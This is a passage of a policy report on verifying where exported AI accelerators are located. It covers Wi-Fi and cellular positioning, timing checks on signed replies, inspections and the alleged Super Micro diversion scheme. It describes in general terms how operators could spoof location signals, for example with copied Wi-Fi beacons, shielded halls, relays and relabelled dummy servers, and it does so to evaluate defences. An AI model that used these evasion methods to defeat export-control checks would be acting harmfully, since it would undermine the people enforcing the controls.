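x = Σ w_i · a_i / Σ w_i

Here a_i is the mapped position of access point i, and w_i is a weight that grows with its signal strength. If a device detects two access points 60 meters apart and gives the nearer one twice the weight, it places itself 20 meters from that one. Leith estimates that a single identifier locates a phone to within tens of meters.

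A device's true position affects the result only through the identifiers and signal strengths the device reports, and neither is hard to imitate. A beacon carries no signature that a stranger could check, and anyone within range can copy its identifier. According to Rye and Levin, the Apple and Google services don't require a device to prove that it can detect the access points it lists. Apple's service answered a single request, sent from one continent, about access points on two others.

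### Moving an iPod to New York

Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues were the first to attack a public Wi-Fi positioning service in practice, in *Attacks on public WLAN-based positioning systems* (2009). Their target was Skyhook, whose map Apple's iPhones and iPods used at the time. The technical report version, *iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* (2012), describes each test.

In a place without Wi-Fi coverage, the researchers broadcast the identifiers of four New York access points, taken from a public database. An iPod in Europe then displayed a position in New York. Where the iPod could also detect real access points, the software gave no position because the real and imitated access points were too far apart. The attack worked again after the researchers blocked the real signals.

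An iPhone's location was harder to spoof because the phone also used cell towers. When the Wi-Fi position was an ocean away from the cellular one, the phone ignored it. The researchers could still move the displayed position by about 1 km, which was within the error of the cellular estimate. They didn't try to block or imitate the cell towers, but they cite work showing that this is possible.

They also tested a Skyhook plug-in that reported a laptop's position to websites, and it accepted the same false positions. They concluded that a website couldn't use the plug-in to verify where its users were, because a user could fake the location. This is the relevant case for AI chips, because a dishonest data center operator would also be deceiving someone else with its own equipment, whereas in the other tests the device's owner was the victim.

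The map was vulnerable too. In one test, the iPod sent Skyhook a list of copied identifiers plus that of a real access point not yet on the map, and Skyhook added the real one about 1 km from its true location. The researchers then ran a second device with the same identifier on their campus for several days. Ordinary users nearby unknowingly reported it, and Skyhook moved the entry to the campus. The researchers concede that moving an entry this way works only if more reports come from the new place than from the old one.

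Rye and Levin describe a later study that deceived Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's services with the same combination of copied and blocked signals used against Skyhook. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) still lists copied beacons among the working attacks on Wi-Fi positioning.

### What anyone can read out of the maps

Rye and Levin studied the privacy of people who own access points, but their results also show that Apple's map is extensive and that anyone can query it. Manufacturers take their access points' identifiers from blocks that a standards body assigns and publishes. The researchers guessed about 1.1 billion identifiers within those blocks and asked Apple's service for the position of each. Only 2.8 million, or 0.25 percent, matched an access point on the map. But Apple's replies also included the positions of up to 400 others nearby, so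 the researchers collected 491 million positions. This took about four days from one computer in the United States, and Apple required no account or payment. Over a year of further queries, they collected more than 2 billion.

To check the positions, the researchers compared Apple's map with WiGLE, a database that volunteers compile by driving around with receivers. Apple had a position for 90 percent of about 60,000 recently updated WiGLE entries, and 98 percent of those positions were within 1 km of WiGLE's. They also looked up 10 million access points every day for a month. Only 6,002 moved more than 1 km, though about 8 percent had disappeared from the map by the end.

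Phones continually update the current maps used for Wi-Fi positioning. In Rye and Levin's tests, a new access point appeared on Apple's map after two to seven days, and one that they switched off disappeared after about a week. Mike Borza's objection in Semiconductor Engineering that the map of hotspots Google once made is "quite obsolete" may be true of a map made by survey cars, but it doesn't apply to maps that phones keep current. Borza works at Synopsys.

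However, a good map helps a dishonest operator as much as a verifier. An operator in Shanghai can use it to look up which access points surround the licensed data center in Kuala Lumpur without going there.

Mainland China is almost missing from the results, with only thousands of access points, although Hong Kong and Macau are well covered. The researchers suspect that Chinese restrictions on geographic data are the reason. A later talk, *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi Positioning Systems* (Rye, 2024), reported that Apple has a separate service for China, which anyone in the world can query. A verifier who finds no matches for a list of access points in Apple's main service should try the Chinese one before concluding that the lookup has failed.

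### What has changed since

Apple changed its privacy page in March 2024 to let owners keep an access point off its map by adding a suffix to the network's name. Google had offered this option since at least 2016. SpaceX began randomizing the identifiers of its Starlink routers and, according to Rye, extended this to all its products in April 2024. GL.iNet, which makes travel routers, told the researchers it had no plans to randomize identifiers but later changed its mind.

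As of August 2024, Rye was still asking Apple to require authentication, limit the number of queries and return fewer extra positions. *Buy it Now, Track Me Later* (2025) reports a month of daily lookups on Apple's service in early 2025, using identifiers that researchers had read from photos in online auctions. In Leith's measurements, published in October 2026, one reply to an old iPhone still listed 400 nearby access points.

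All of these changes protect people from being tracked through their routers, but none would make a device prove that it was near the access points on its list. Randomization also makes positioning somewhat worse, because an access point that changes its identifier at every restart has to be mapped again each time.

### Cellular positioning

A phone can find its own position from cell towers in a similar way. Each tower broadcasts an identifier for its cell, and the phone looks up where that cell is. Leith's iPhone downloaded maps of cells for areas of about 220 by 130 km, presumably so that it could look up cells without asking Apple each time. He estimates that a position based on a cell identifier is accurate to hundreds of meters, because a cell covers a much larger area than a Wi-Fi access point does.

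Timing gives better results. In one 4G method, the handset measures when special signals from several towers arrive. If the towers transmit at the same moment, the differences in arrival time depend on the differences in distance:

c · (t_i − t_1) = ‖x − a_i‖ − ‖x − a_1‖

Here a_i is the position of tower i, t_i is the arrival time of its signal, x is the handset's position and c is the speed of light. As in GPS, the handset's clock error cancels out, but the towers' clocks have to agree. A disagreement of 0.1 microseconds causes an error of 30 meters in the difference in distance. In 4G the handset normally sends its measurements to the mobile carrier, which knows where its towers are and computes the position. 5G also lets the handset compute the position from data the carrier supplies.

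The network can also take the measurements itself. Every 4G tower already times its handsets, because signals from distant handsets would otherwise arrive late and overlap with others. The tower tells each handset how much earlier to transmit, in steps of 0.52 microseconds. That time covers the trip in both directions, so one step corresponds to a distance of

0.52 µs × 300 m/µs ÷ 2 ≈ 78 m

5G adds ways to locate a handset by timing a signal's round trip to each of several towers, which doesn't require synchronized clocks, and by measuring the direction a signal comes from.

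| Method | Who measures | Who computes the position | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up cell identifiers | Handset | Handset or map service | The handset, the signals around it and the map |
| Differences in arrival time | Handset | Carrier in 4G; carrier or handset in 5G | The handset, the signals around it and the carrier's data |
| Round trips and signals received at the towers | Carrier's towers, with the handset's cooperation | Carrier | The carrier, and the handset's timing |

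### The carrier as a witness

A remote verifier should put little weight on a position that a device computes from cell identifiers. The broadcasts that contain these identifiers are unsigned even in 4G and 5G, so the operator can imitate them. The operator can also edit the computed position. *Guardian Positioning System* mentions replayed signals and false base stations as attacks on this kind of positioning.

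A position the carrier computes from its own towers is better evidence. The operator near Kuala Lumpur doesn't own the towers or keep the carrier's records. It also can't easily pose as the carrier, because handsets and networks have authenticated each other since 3G, using a secret key stored on the SIM card and known to the carrier that issued it. The measurement therefore comes from a party with no obvious interest in where the rack is.

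But the verifier then depends on the carrier. A Malaysian carrier answers to Malaysian law, which may forbid it from giving a customer's location to a foreign agency, and BIS has no power to compel it. Its records might be wrong, and an operator with a lot of money at stake could pay one of its employees to change them. If the local government were protecting the smugglers, it could pressure the carrier directly. A license could require the operator to consent to these checks, but it couldn't ensure that the carrier answers them truthfully.

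Using a SIM card from an American carrier would reduce reliance on the local one. When the card roams in Malaysia, the Malaysian network has to involve the American carrier in authenticating it, so the American carrier learns which foreign network the card has joined. BIS could ask the carrier for this information under American law. This would identify only the country, but that is often enough. The country is less certain near a border, where towers also reach handsets on the other side. The messages between carriers are another weak point, because they travel over SS7 and Diameter, which IAPS lists among the protocols with long histories of exploitation.

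Either carrier would be confirming only where a SIM card is. An operator could leave a modem containing the card in Kuala Lumpur and connect it to a rack in Shanghai through a network tunnel, and both carriers would truthfully report that the card was in Malaysia.

### Inside the data hall

Accelerators have no radio, so each of these methods would need new hardware. According to Brass and Aarne's paper for IAPS, such methods typically require at least an antenna on the chip. The operator could instead plug a Wi-Fi receiver into the host computer, but that receiver would belong to the operator.

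Wi-Fi and cellular signals would reach a receiver inside a data center more easily than satellite signals, which rarely get through the roof, but reception would still be poor. An access point transmitting 100 milliwatts produces about −60 dBm at 100 meters in the open, and receivers can read beacons down to roughly −90 dBm. A receiver in the hall might therefore just manage to detect an access point across the street through one concrete wall, but not through two. Cell towers transmit with more power, and phones can use weaker signals than Wi-Fi receivers can, so cellular reception should work more often. Metal racks further weaken any signal that gets inside.

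An honest operator could therefore easily have a hall in which the only Wi-Fi comes from its own access points. New ones installed last week aren't on the map, and ones brought from another site may briefly appear at their old address.

Poor reception helps a dishonest operator. Tippenhauer and colleagues had to block real signals before they could deceive a device in a city, but they could skip this step where there was no Wi-Fi coverage. A shielded hall in Shanghai is permanently cut off from outside signals in the same way. The operator can decide which transmitters to allow inside, what identifiers they broadcast and how strong their signals are, and can remove any that contradict the others.

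Most operators wouldn't need to transmit anything. If the list of access points passes through the host computer, the operator can replace it with a list from Kuala Lumpur before the accelerator signs it. The operator can also interfere with the location lookup if the device does it over the operator's network. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes in Semiconductor Engineering how a private data center can impersonate the outside servers that a chip uses to find its location, unless the chip authenticates them. The verifier can avoid this by doing the lookup itself, but it still relies on the list it received.

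### Why 50 meters can be worth less than 500 kilometers

Brass and Aarne give an accuracy of about 50 to 500 meters for these methods under optimal conditions, which in theory is good enough for a site claim in many places. But the figure assumes a genuine list of transmitters, so it doesn't measure how often operators send a false one.

Suppose 95 percent of operators who haven't moved their racks send a list of nearby Wi-Fi access points that matches the licensed site, and 80 percent of those who have moved them send one copied from that site. A matching list then reduces the odds of diversion by only about a sixth, since 80/95 is 0.84. A better map of access points could cut the error from 500 meters to 5 without changing either percentage, because a copied list gives the same position as a genuine one. A carrier's statement that a device is somewhere in Malaysia is much less precise,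 but it can be stronger evidence if the device is tied to the chip, because the operator can't write the statement.

The maps provide one check that doesn't need the operator's report. An inspector could note the identifiers of the access points in the hall, and the verifier could look them up from its own office every week. If the maps showed them in another city, the verifier would have reason to investigate, but a smuggler can move the chips and leave the access points behind.

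### A sealed radio module

A chip maker could try to close these gaps by putting a radio module in a tamper-resistant casing and binding it to the accelerator. The module would use its own secret key to sign the list of signals it detects, along with a random number from the verifier. The host computer could pass the list on but not edit it, and the verifier would reject an old list.

With Wi-Fi alone, the module would still sign whatever the operator broadcast in the hall. Signed beacons would prevent the operator from inventing them, but Tippenhauer and colleagues point out that an attacker could still relay genuine ones from elsewhere. They write that preventing this would require access points and devices to authenticate each other and either keep their clocks tightly synchronized or time each other's replies to the nanosecond. A nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance,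 and millisecond precision could be enough to check which country a chip is in. But the owners of ordinary access points around Kuala Lumpur would still all have to change their software, and they have no reason to.

The researchers proposed recognizing each access point by small peculiarities of its radio signal, which are much harder to copy than a number. This needs special receivers and an initial survey, and they concede that a sophisticated attacker could record and replay the signal.

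A cellular module with a SIM card gives considerably stronger evidence. The carrier's towers authenticate the module and time its transmissions. A false base station in the hall would fail authentication, provided the module refuses 2G, in which the handset doesn't check the network. Relaying the radio signals from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai would probably fail too, because the fiber would add at least 38 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary 4G can correct for only 0.67 milliseconds, or 100 km of distance. A relay from Gdansk to Kaliningrad, 100 km away, would be near the limit, so the verifier should ask the carrier for the measured distance as well as the name of the cell.

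The module would need an antenna outside the metal server case, perhaps on the roof. The carrier, unlike a GPS receiver, times a round trip with its own clock, so the delay of a long antenna cable adds to the measured distance. A 100-meter cable makes the module appear about 150 meters farther away, which is too little to affect a claim about which country it is in.

The operator's best remaining option would be to separate the module from the accelerator. A shared key isn't enough to prevent this, because the two can exchange signed messages through a tunnel as easily as through a wire on the same board. The maker could solder the module next to the accelerator and design both to stop working if someone removes it. Or the accelerator could time the module's replies, and a reply within one microsecond would put the module within 150 meters. Both solutions work only if the operator can't tamper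 with the hardware. So does the carrier's timing, since a modified module could transmit early and appear closer than it is.

This design could support a country claim against an operator of the covert class, but, like a built-in satellite receiver, it would not help with accelerators already in the field. Every module would need a subscription, reception in the hall and a carrier willing to report its measurements, and the verifier would still have to trust that carrier. A trusted server could instead time the accelerator's own signed replies over the internet, which would give a coarser limit on distance but would not need the radio, the SIM card or the carrier.

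## Whether several weak signals add up to good evidence

Satellite positions, IP lookups and lists of nearby access points can each be false. Combining them, which engineers call layering, might still expose a dishonest operator who makes a mistake while trying to falsify them all and keep them consistent for years. Whether this works for AI chips depends on how many separate things the operator has to falsify, which is often fewer than the number of signals.

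### The case for layering

GeoComply, which sells location checks to companies such as the betting firm FanDuel, argues in *Spatial Safeguards* for combining several location signals. It accepts that a cheat can falsify any one signal, but argues that falsifying several together is harder. To beat a check on GPS alone, a cheat needs one false position. To beat a system that compares GPS with the IP address, reply times, cell towers, Wi-Fi and the device's own characteristics, the cheat must falsify each one and make them all agree. GeoComply calls doing this consistently a "near-impossibility."

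The argument is partly right. In the 2009 attack on Wi-Fi positioning, an iPhone ignored a false Wi-Fi position because cell towers placed the phone on another continent. A verifier who collects four signals will catch an operator that falsifies three and forgets the fourth. Similarly, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It then began to draw on a much broader range of information about each state.

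GeoComply offers little evidence, however. Its article includes no test results or false alarm rate. The company's government relations manager wrote the article, and the company sells what it recommends. GeoComply also concedes that the most dangerous attackers falsify several signals together so that every check passes, but it doesn't estimate how often they succeed, which is the number the verifier most needs.

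GeoComply's article is also about a different kind of cheating, the misuse of AI services, including by networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Each account needs its own plausible device, address and history, so cheating takes more work as the number of accounts grows. An operator that has smuggled its chips needs only one fixed false location for the whole data hall. If the chips spent a few weeks at the licensed site first, the operator also has real readings from there to copy.

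GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, says that GPS can locate phones and laptops but that locating AI chips requires timing their signed replies to trusted servers. The paper urges Congress to pass the bill, which would presumably bring GeoComply business. But the company also sells checks that use GPS, Wi-Fi and cell towers, so it is notable that it doesn't propose them for chips.

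### Four checks that one operator controls

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a verifier runs four checks on each chip: a satellite position, an IP lookup, a list of Wi-Fi access points and a list of cell towers. A diverted chip passes each check with probability 0.2. If the checks are independent, it passes all four with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

If four independent checks each have a 0.2 chance of being beaten, 16 of 10,000 diverted chips would get through. Independence means that an operator that has beaten one check is no more likely than any other to beat the next, which is hard to believe when the same operator controls all four. If whatever defeats one check also defeats the others, the probability of beating all four stays near 0.2, and about 2,000 chips get through.

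Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let c be the share of diverted chips whose operators can falsify all four signals at once, and let r be the chance that any other diverted chip passes a given check. Each check still passes 20 percent of diverted chips overall, so

c + (1 − c)·r = 0.2

P(passes all four) = c + (1 − c)·r⁴

| Share of diverted chips whose operators can falsify everything (c) | Diverted chips that pass all four checks, out of 10,000 |
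|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1% | 113 |
| 5% | 506 |
| 20% | 2,000 |

If only 1 percent of the chips belong to such operators, seven times as many pass the checks as simple multiplication would give. More checks of the same kind would hardly help, because those 100 chips would pass them all. The verifier would do better to spend the money on a single check that these operators can't falsify.

Extra checks also flag more honest operators. Suppose an honest cluster passes each check 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent. One check flags 50 of 1,000 honest clusters. Four checks flag 185 if one mismatch is enough to flag a cluster, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. If there are also 10 diverted clusters whose operators control all four signals, 2 of them pass whether the verifier runs one check or four. The three extra checks therefore nearly quadruple the false alarms and catch no more diverted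 clusters.

Averaging the signals into a single score reduces the false alarms but can also hide spoofing, because a spoofed trace scores well on any signal that can't detect that attack, which raises its average. In the preprint *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification*, Ootani (2026) scored phone positions on up to five signals, such as the speed between readings and the distance between the GPS position and the one from cell towers or Wi-Fi. The test used 10,000 simulated traces, 6,000 of them spoofed. The best pair of signals reached an F1 score of 0.84, while all five together reached only 0.67. (F1 combines the share of spoofed traces caught with the share of flagged traces that were spoofed, and a perfect score is 1.)

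These were mostly simulated phones, and a speed check gives no information about a rack that never moves. But the problem with averaging should apply to any score built this way. Ootani also concedes that an attacker who controls the GPS, network and sensor signals evades all five checks, but thinks the score is still useful for sending doubtful cases to a stronger check. On a real phone, a false position 550 meters from the true one passed every time at a lenient threshold. A stricter threshold sent all 60 readings to the stronger check, which Ootani assumed would never err.

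### When signals share a source

Signals are independent only if the operator has to do something different to falsify each one. In a data center, several signals often pass through the same point.

| Shared point | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Host computer | Satellite positions, Wi-Fi lists and cell identifiers that the host collects and forwards |
| Roof antenna and its cable | The position from every receiver connected to it |
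| Gateway | The IP lookup for every chip behind it, and traceroutes toward them |
| Registry record or geofeed | Every geolocation database that copies it |

A verifier who receives a satellite position, a Wi-Fi list and a cell identifier from the same host computer is relying on a single source, which the operator controls.

Measurements by outsiders are more independent. A mobile carrier's record of where it detected a modem doesn't pass through the host, and neither does the internet provider's record of where it delivers the gateway's connection. To falsify both, the operator would need help from people inside both companies.

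But independent signals can all be accurate and still not locate the chip. If the operator ships its rack to Shanghai and leaves the rooftop receiver, the modem and the gateway near Kuala Lumpur, all three give their true positions and agree with each other. Adding a fourth device in the same building would not reveal the move. Combining signals helps against this operator only if at least one comes from the accelerator itself or from someone who has seen it.

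### Trackers that the smuggler does not know about

Satellite and cellular positioning work much better before the chips reach a data hall. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments of servers they considered likely to end up in China (Maritime Professional, *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Five people in the server supply chain also said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell, Super Micro and other makers. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the boxes of a Dell shipment and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Reuters could not determine how often the authorities used trackers.

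Reuters does not describe the technology, but commercial trackers usually take a satellite fix or look up nearby cell towers, then report over the mobile network. This works well for shipments because the boxes spend hours on trucks and at airports, where reception is far better than under a data center's roof. The tracker works while the chips have no power. It also belongs to the investigator and has its own connection, so its report never passes through the operator's host or gateway. Most importantly, the person holding the goods doesn't know there is a signal to falsify.

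Smugglers responded by searching for the trackers, and two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for them.

A regulator could not easily turn this tactic into a general rule. If every license came with a tracker, every operator would know to look for it, and a smuggler could leave it in the warehouse. Secret tracking also creates commercial problems for chipmakers. The month before the report, China's cyberspace regulator had summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained backdoors. Nvidia responded to the report by saying that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025). The trackers are best suited to investigating particular suspects. Prosecutors can more easily use the results in court if agents get a warrant first.

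### Site inspections and the Super Micro case

An inspector who visits the data hall doesn't depend on any radio signal. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but labor-intensive and costly, and BIS has a small budget. They recommend reserving inspections for high-risk exports and cases where other evidence has raised doubts. In their outline, the inspector compares the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to BIS, which requires good records. License applications and export filings show what an operator has received over time, but not what it holds at a site today.

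The Super Micro case is the best-documented attempt to deceive such inspections. Most of the details come from the indictment and remain allegations against co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer," pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four conspiracy counts: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice.

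The scheme apparently passed all three checks that the indictment describes. In late 2024, when the Southeast Asian customer's orders had grown large, Super Micro's compliance team began an audit. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" company auditor to carry it out. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants also helped produce false leases to make it look as though the customer had enough data center space for its purchases.

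A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled the customer's warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers, according to the Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, the customer was allegedly paying to entertain Super Micro's compliance worker elsewhere. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

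In December 2025, BIS sent its own officer. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it, and the Justice Department has published the images.

These checks appeared to have several layers, with purchase records, leases, serial numbers, rows of boxes and a man from the customer's law firm to answer questions. According to the indictment, the conspirators had supplied or staged all of them, so the layers were consistent but false. The camera footage was useful because the conspirators had apparently not thought about it.

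Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who meet them against names submitted in advance, test that equipment works and examine stickers for tampering. They suggest using serial numbers only for screening, and attestation to confirm a chip's identity. If all 2,107 units had been dummies, an inspector would have exposed the deception by requesting a signature from one chosen at random. Servers in storage have to be plugged in first, which may take an hour or two, but this adds little time to a visit that already involves a flight.

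Even an accurate result shows only where a chip was when it was checked. GeoComply's paper cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Nvidia chips that had been installed in data centers abroad, then dismantled and shipped to China after the equipment passed inspection. If the report is right, the inspectors may have correctly reported that real chips were in the right place.

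### Video and return requests

Remote video is cheaper, so a verifier can use it more often. Avellar and Grunewald describe two forms and rate both as moderately effective. In the first, fixed cameras in the hall send continuous footage, with each camera in view of another so that tampering is visible. In the second, a member of the operator's staff carries a camera through the hall while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The instructions make it harder to play back old footage, but software that generates convincing video in real time could defeat either form. A combination of cameras and laser scanners, already used in nuclear safeguards, would be harder to deceive because the lasers detect movement directly. The cameras and scanners are independent if the verifier owns and seals both.

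With random return requests, BIS would not have to trust a picture. It would keep a register of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. No regulator does this for AI chips yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's potential effectiveness as high.

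Its value comes from sampling. If an operator has diverted a fraction f of its chips and the verifier requests n of them, the chance that at least one request falls on a diverted chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A random sample of 20 chips has an 88 percent chance of including at least one moved chip if the operator has moved a tenth of its chips, but only an 18 percent chance if it has moved one in a hundred. To reach 95 percent in the second case, the verifier would have to request about 300 chips. The method is therefore much better at detecting a missing rack in a small cluster than a few missing chips in a huge one.

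The burden on honest operators should be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. They also suggest that BIS could lend a spare while it holds the original. However, in the newest rack-sized systems several chips share a board, so an operator would probably have to ship the whole board.

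A return request also has gaps. The flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could recover a particular chip quickly might get it back through customs in time, though doing this repeatedly would be expensive and risky. An operator could also send a different chip with the right sticker, and embassy staff would have to power it up and check its signature to detect the swap.

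### Matching the evidence to the operator

A verifier can put these checks together in four steps.

1. Decide how hard the operator might try to cheat, and assume the covertly adversarial class (willing to spend a lot, but anxious to stay hidden) unless there is a good reason to choose another.
2. For each piece of evidence, write down who produces it, who forwards it and who could change it. Count all the pieces that one person could falsify in one place as a single piece.
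3. Require the evidence in the table for that class, and set the deadlines in the license before the chips ship.
4. When the evidence conflicts or stops arriving, take the action in the last column.

| Operator | Evidence to require | What a mismatch should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | IP lookup, inventory records and an occasional video walkthrough | A written explanation within two weeks; if it is unconvincing, a walkthrough directed by an auditor and a move to the covert class |
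| Covertly adversarial | Signed, timed replies from every chip, and random return requests | A return request for the chips concerned within 48 hours; if it fails, an on-site inspection with powered-on chips and a halt to further shipments |
| Openly adversarial | The verifier's own staff and sealed equipment at the site, or no license | Immediate suspension of the license and a criminal or diplomatic referral |

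The verifier can still use the weak signals for every class, but only to decide where to look next. An IP lookup that places a Malaysian cluster in Singapore should prompt an email, because dozens of honest clusters in every thousand could produce the same result. A chip's failure to arrive at the embassy within 48 hours is far more serious, and would itself be a violation if the license included return requests.

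## Timing a signed reply from the chip

An operator that might spend heavily on cheating should have to supply signed, timed replies from every chip, because it can delay a chip's reply to a landmark server but can't make the reply arrive sooner than light could have carried it.

Satellite positions, IP lookups and Wi-Fi lists all depend on something the operator can supply, while a timing check depends on the chip's key and the verifier's own clock. An ordinary clock is good enough because it has to be accurate for only a few milliseconds. Over a 6-millisecond measurement, a quartz clock that drifts by 10 parts per million is wrong by 60 nanoseconds, which gives a distance error of 6 meters.

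Researchers developed most timing schemes for cloud customers who wanted to know whether a provider had moved their data abroad to save money. Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper points out that such a provider is much more like a minimally adversarial operator than a smuggler. Timing still suits AI chips better than the alternatives. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds timing, which it calls ping-based location verification, more robust than other positioning methods, inventory software, video inspections and requests to mail chips in. Avellar and Grunewald, however, give mailed-in chips the same high rating for effectiveness as timing.

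### The exchange between landmark and chip

The IAPS outline of a verification system describes an exchange that works roughly as follows.

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server. The landmark sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with the secret key it received at the factory.
2. The landmark gives the chip's internet address to other landmarks within range of the place where the chip is supposed to be. Each of them opens its own encrypted connection.
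3. Each landmark sends a series of short messages, typically 20, and records how long each answer takes.
4. It keeps the shortest time, converts it into a distance, signs the result and shares it with the other landmarks.
5. The landmarks combine their distances into a region where the chip could be. They repeat the measurement over hours or days before anyone treats a bad result as suspicious.

The time a chip spends signing a reply can't be separated from travel time in the landmark's measurement. If a chip needed 5 milliseconds to sign each answer, it would seem to be up to 500 km farther away than it is. To avoid this, the chip signs before the timed messages, while the two sides set up the connection and agree on a temporary secret key. The timed messages then need only a calculation with that key, which takes a modern processor a few microseconds and adds a few hundred meters to the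 apparent distance.

The accelerator itself must now hold the temporary key, because the landmark times whatever machine holds it. If the accelerator signs and another machine answers the timed messages, the verifier learns the accelerator's identity but the other machine's distance. This is a practical problem because the host computer runs the exchange for most accelerators. The IAPS outline notes that newer products, which put the processor and the accelerator together, limit how far apart the two can be.

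A verifier that doesn't trust the host could include the signing time in its measurement. The limit on distance would still be valid but looser. For a chip near Kuala Lumpur and a landmark in Singapore, a signed answer within 13 milliseconds would rule out China even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip has 7 left for signing. The verifier should not subtract a typical signing time from the result, because a chip that signed faster than usual would then appear closer than it is.

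Keeping the shortest of the 20 times is safe because congestion, detours and slow equipment can only add delay. Every measurement therefore gives a true upper limit on the distance, and the shortest gives the tightest one:

D ≤ ½ · min(RTT₁, …, RTT₂₀) · v

The signal travels to the chip and back, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most half the shortest round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. Suppose 19 replies take about 6.5 milliseconds and one, delayed by other traffic, takes 90. At the speed of light in fiber, the shortest time allows a distance of no more than 650 km, while the average, 10.7 milliseconds, would allow 1,070 km.

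### What six milliseconds rules out

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond and through a vacuum at about 300. The fiber figure gives a tighter limit on the chip's distance, but it assumes that no part of the path uses a faster link, such as radio or a laser through the air. The vacuum figure holds for any link, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

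Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets its fastest reply from the rack near Kuala Lumpur in 6 milliseconds. The rack is then at most 600 km from Singapore if the signal travels by fiber, and at most 900 km even if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, and the Chinese mainland about 2,200 km, so the rack can't be in either. Burma, the nearest country under a US arms embargo, is roughly 1,100 km away, which rules it out too.

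| Fastest round trip to Singapore | Limit in fiber | Limit in vacuum | What the answer excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | China and Burma |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | China, but not Burma |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | China, if no link is faster than fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Neither |

A reply after 30 milliseconds would rule out Europe, where nobody suspected the rack was, but not Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a rack there could easily reply in that time.

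A reply within six milliseconds supports only the exclusion claim. The area within 600 km of Singapore contains most of peninsular Malaysia, but also Singapore and a large part of Sumatra. To support the claim that the chip is in Malaysia, the verifier needs a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and a reply within about 1 millisecond. This limits the distance to 100 km in fiber, which excludes the nearest Indonesian islands, a little over 110 km away. If the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply would have to arrive within 0.7 milliseconds to exclude them.

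AI Frontiers and the IAPS outline both make the point that a slower answer only widens the area where the chip might be. A network tunnel, which can make an IP address appear in another country, therefore doesn't help a smuggler here. If the chip is at x, the gateway at g and the landmark at L, the message has to cover both parts of the journey:

RTT ≥ 2 · (‖x − g‖ + ‖g − L‖) / v ≥ 2 · ‖x − L‖ / v

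If a rack in Shanghai replies through a gateway in Kuala Lumpur, its message travels 3,750 km to the gateway and another 310 km to Singapore. The round trip through fiber takes at least 40.6 milliseconds, compared with at least 38 for a direct connection from Shanghai. An IP lookup would place the rack in Malaysia, and the timing would not rule out China.

Brass and Aarne tried the calculation on real network measurements between data centers. They imagined that a Japanese company buys a chip and that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip could be at most 933 km from Osaka. The nearest corner of China is just outside that range, about 960 km away. Part of North Korea is within it, but they consider it extremely unlikely that a signal from there would reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds,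 so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away, which doesn't rule out China.

The Tokyo result depends on the speed the verifier assumes. Raising it to 300 km per millisecond extends the distance limit from 933 to 1,400 km, which is enough to include Shanghai, about 1,370 km from Osaka. An honest chip in Tokyo would therefore pass at the lower speed and fail at the higher one. A landmark in Tokyo would probably settle the question.

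### Why honest chips answer slowly

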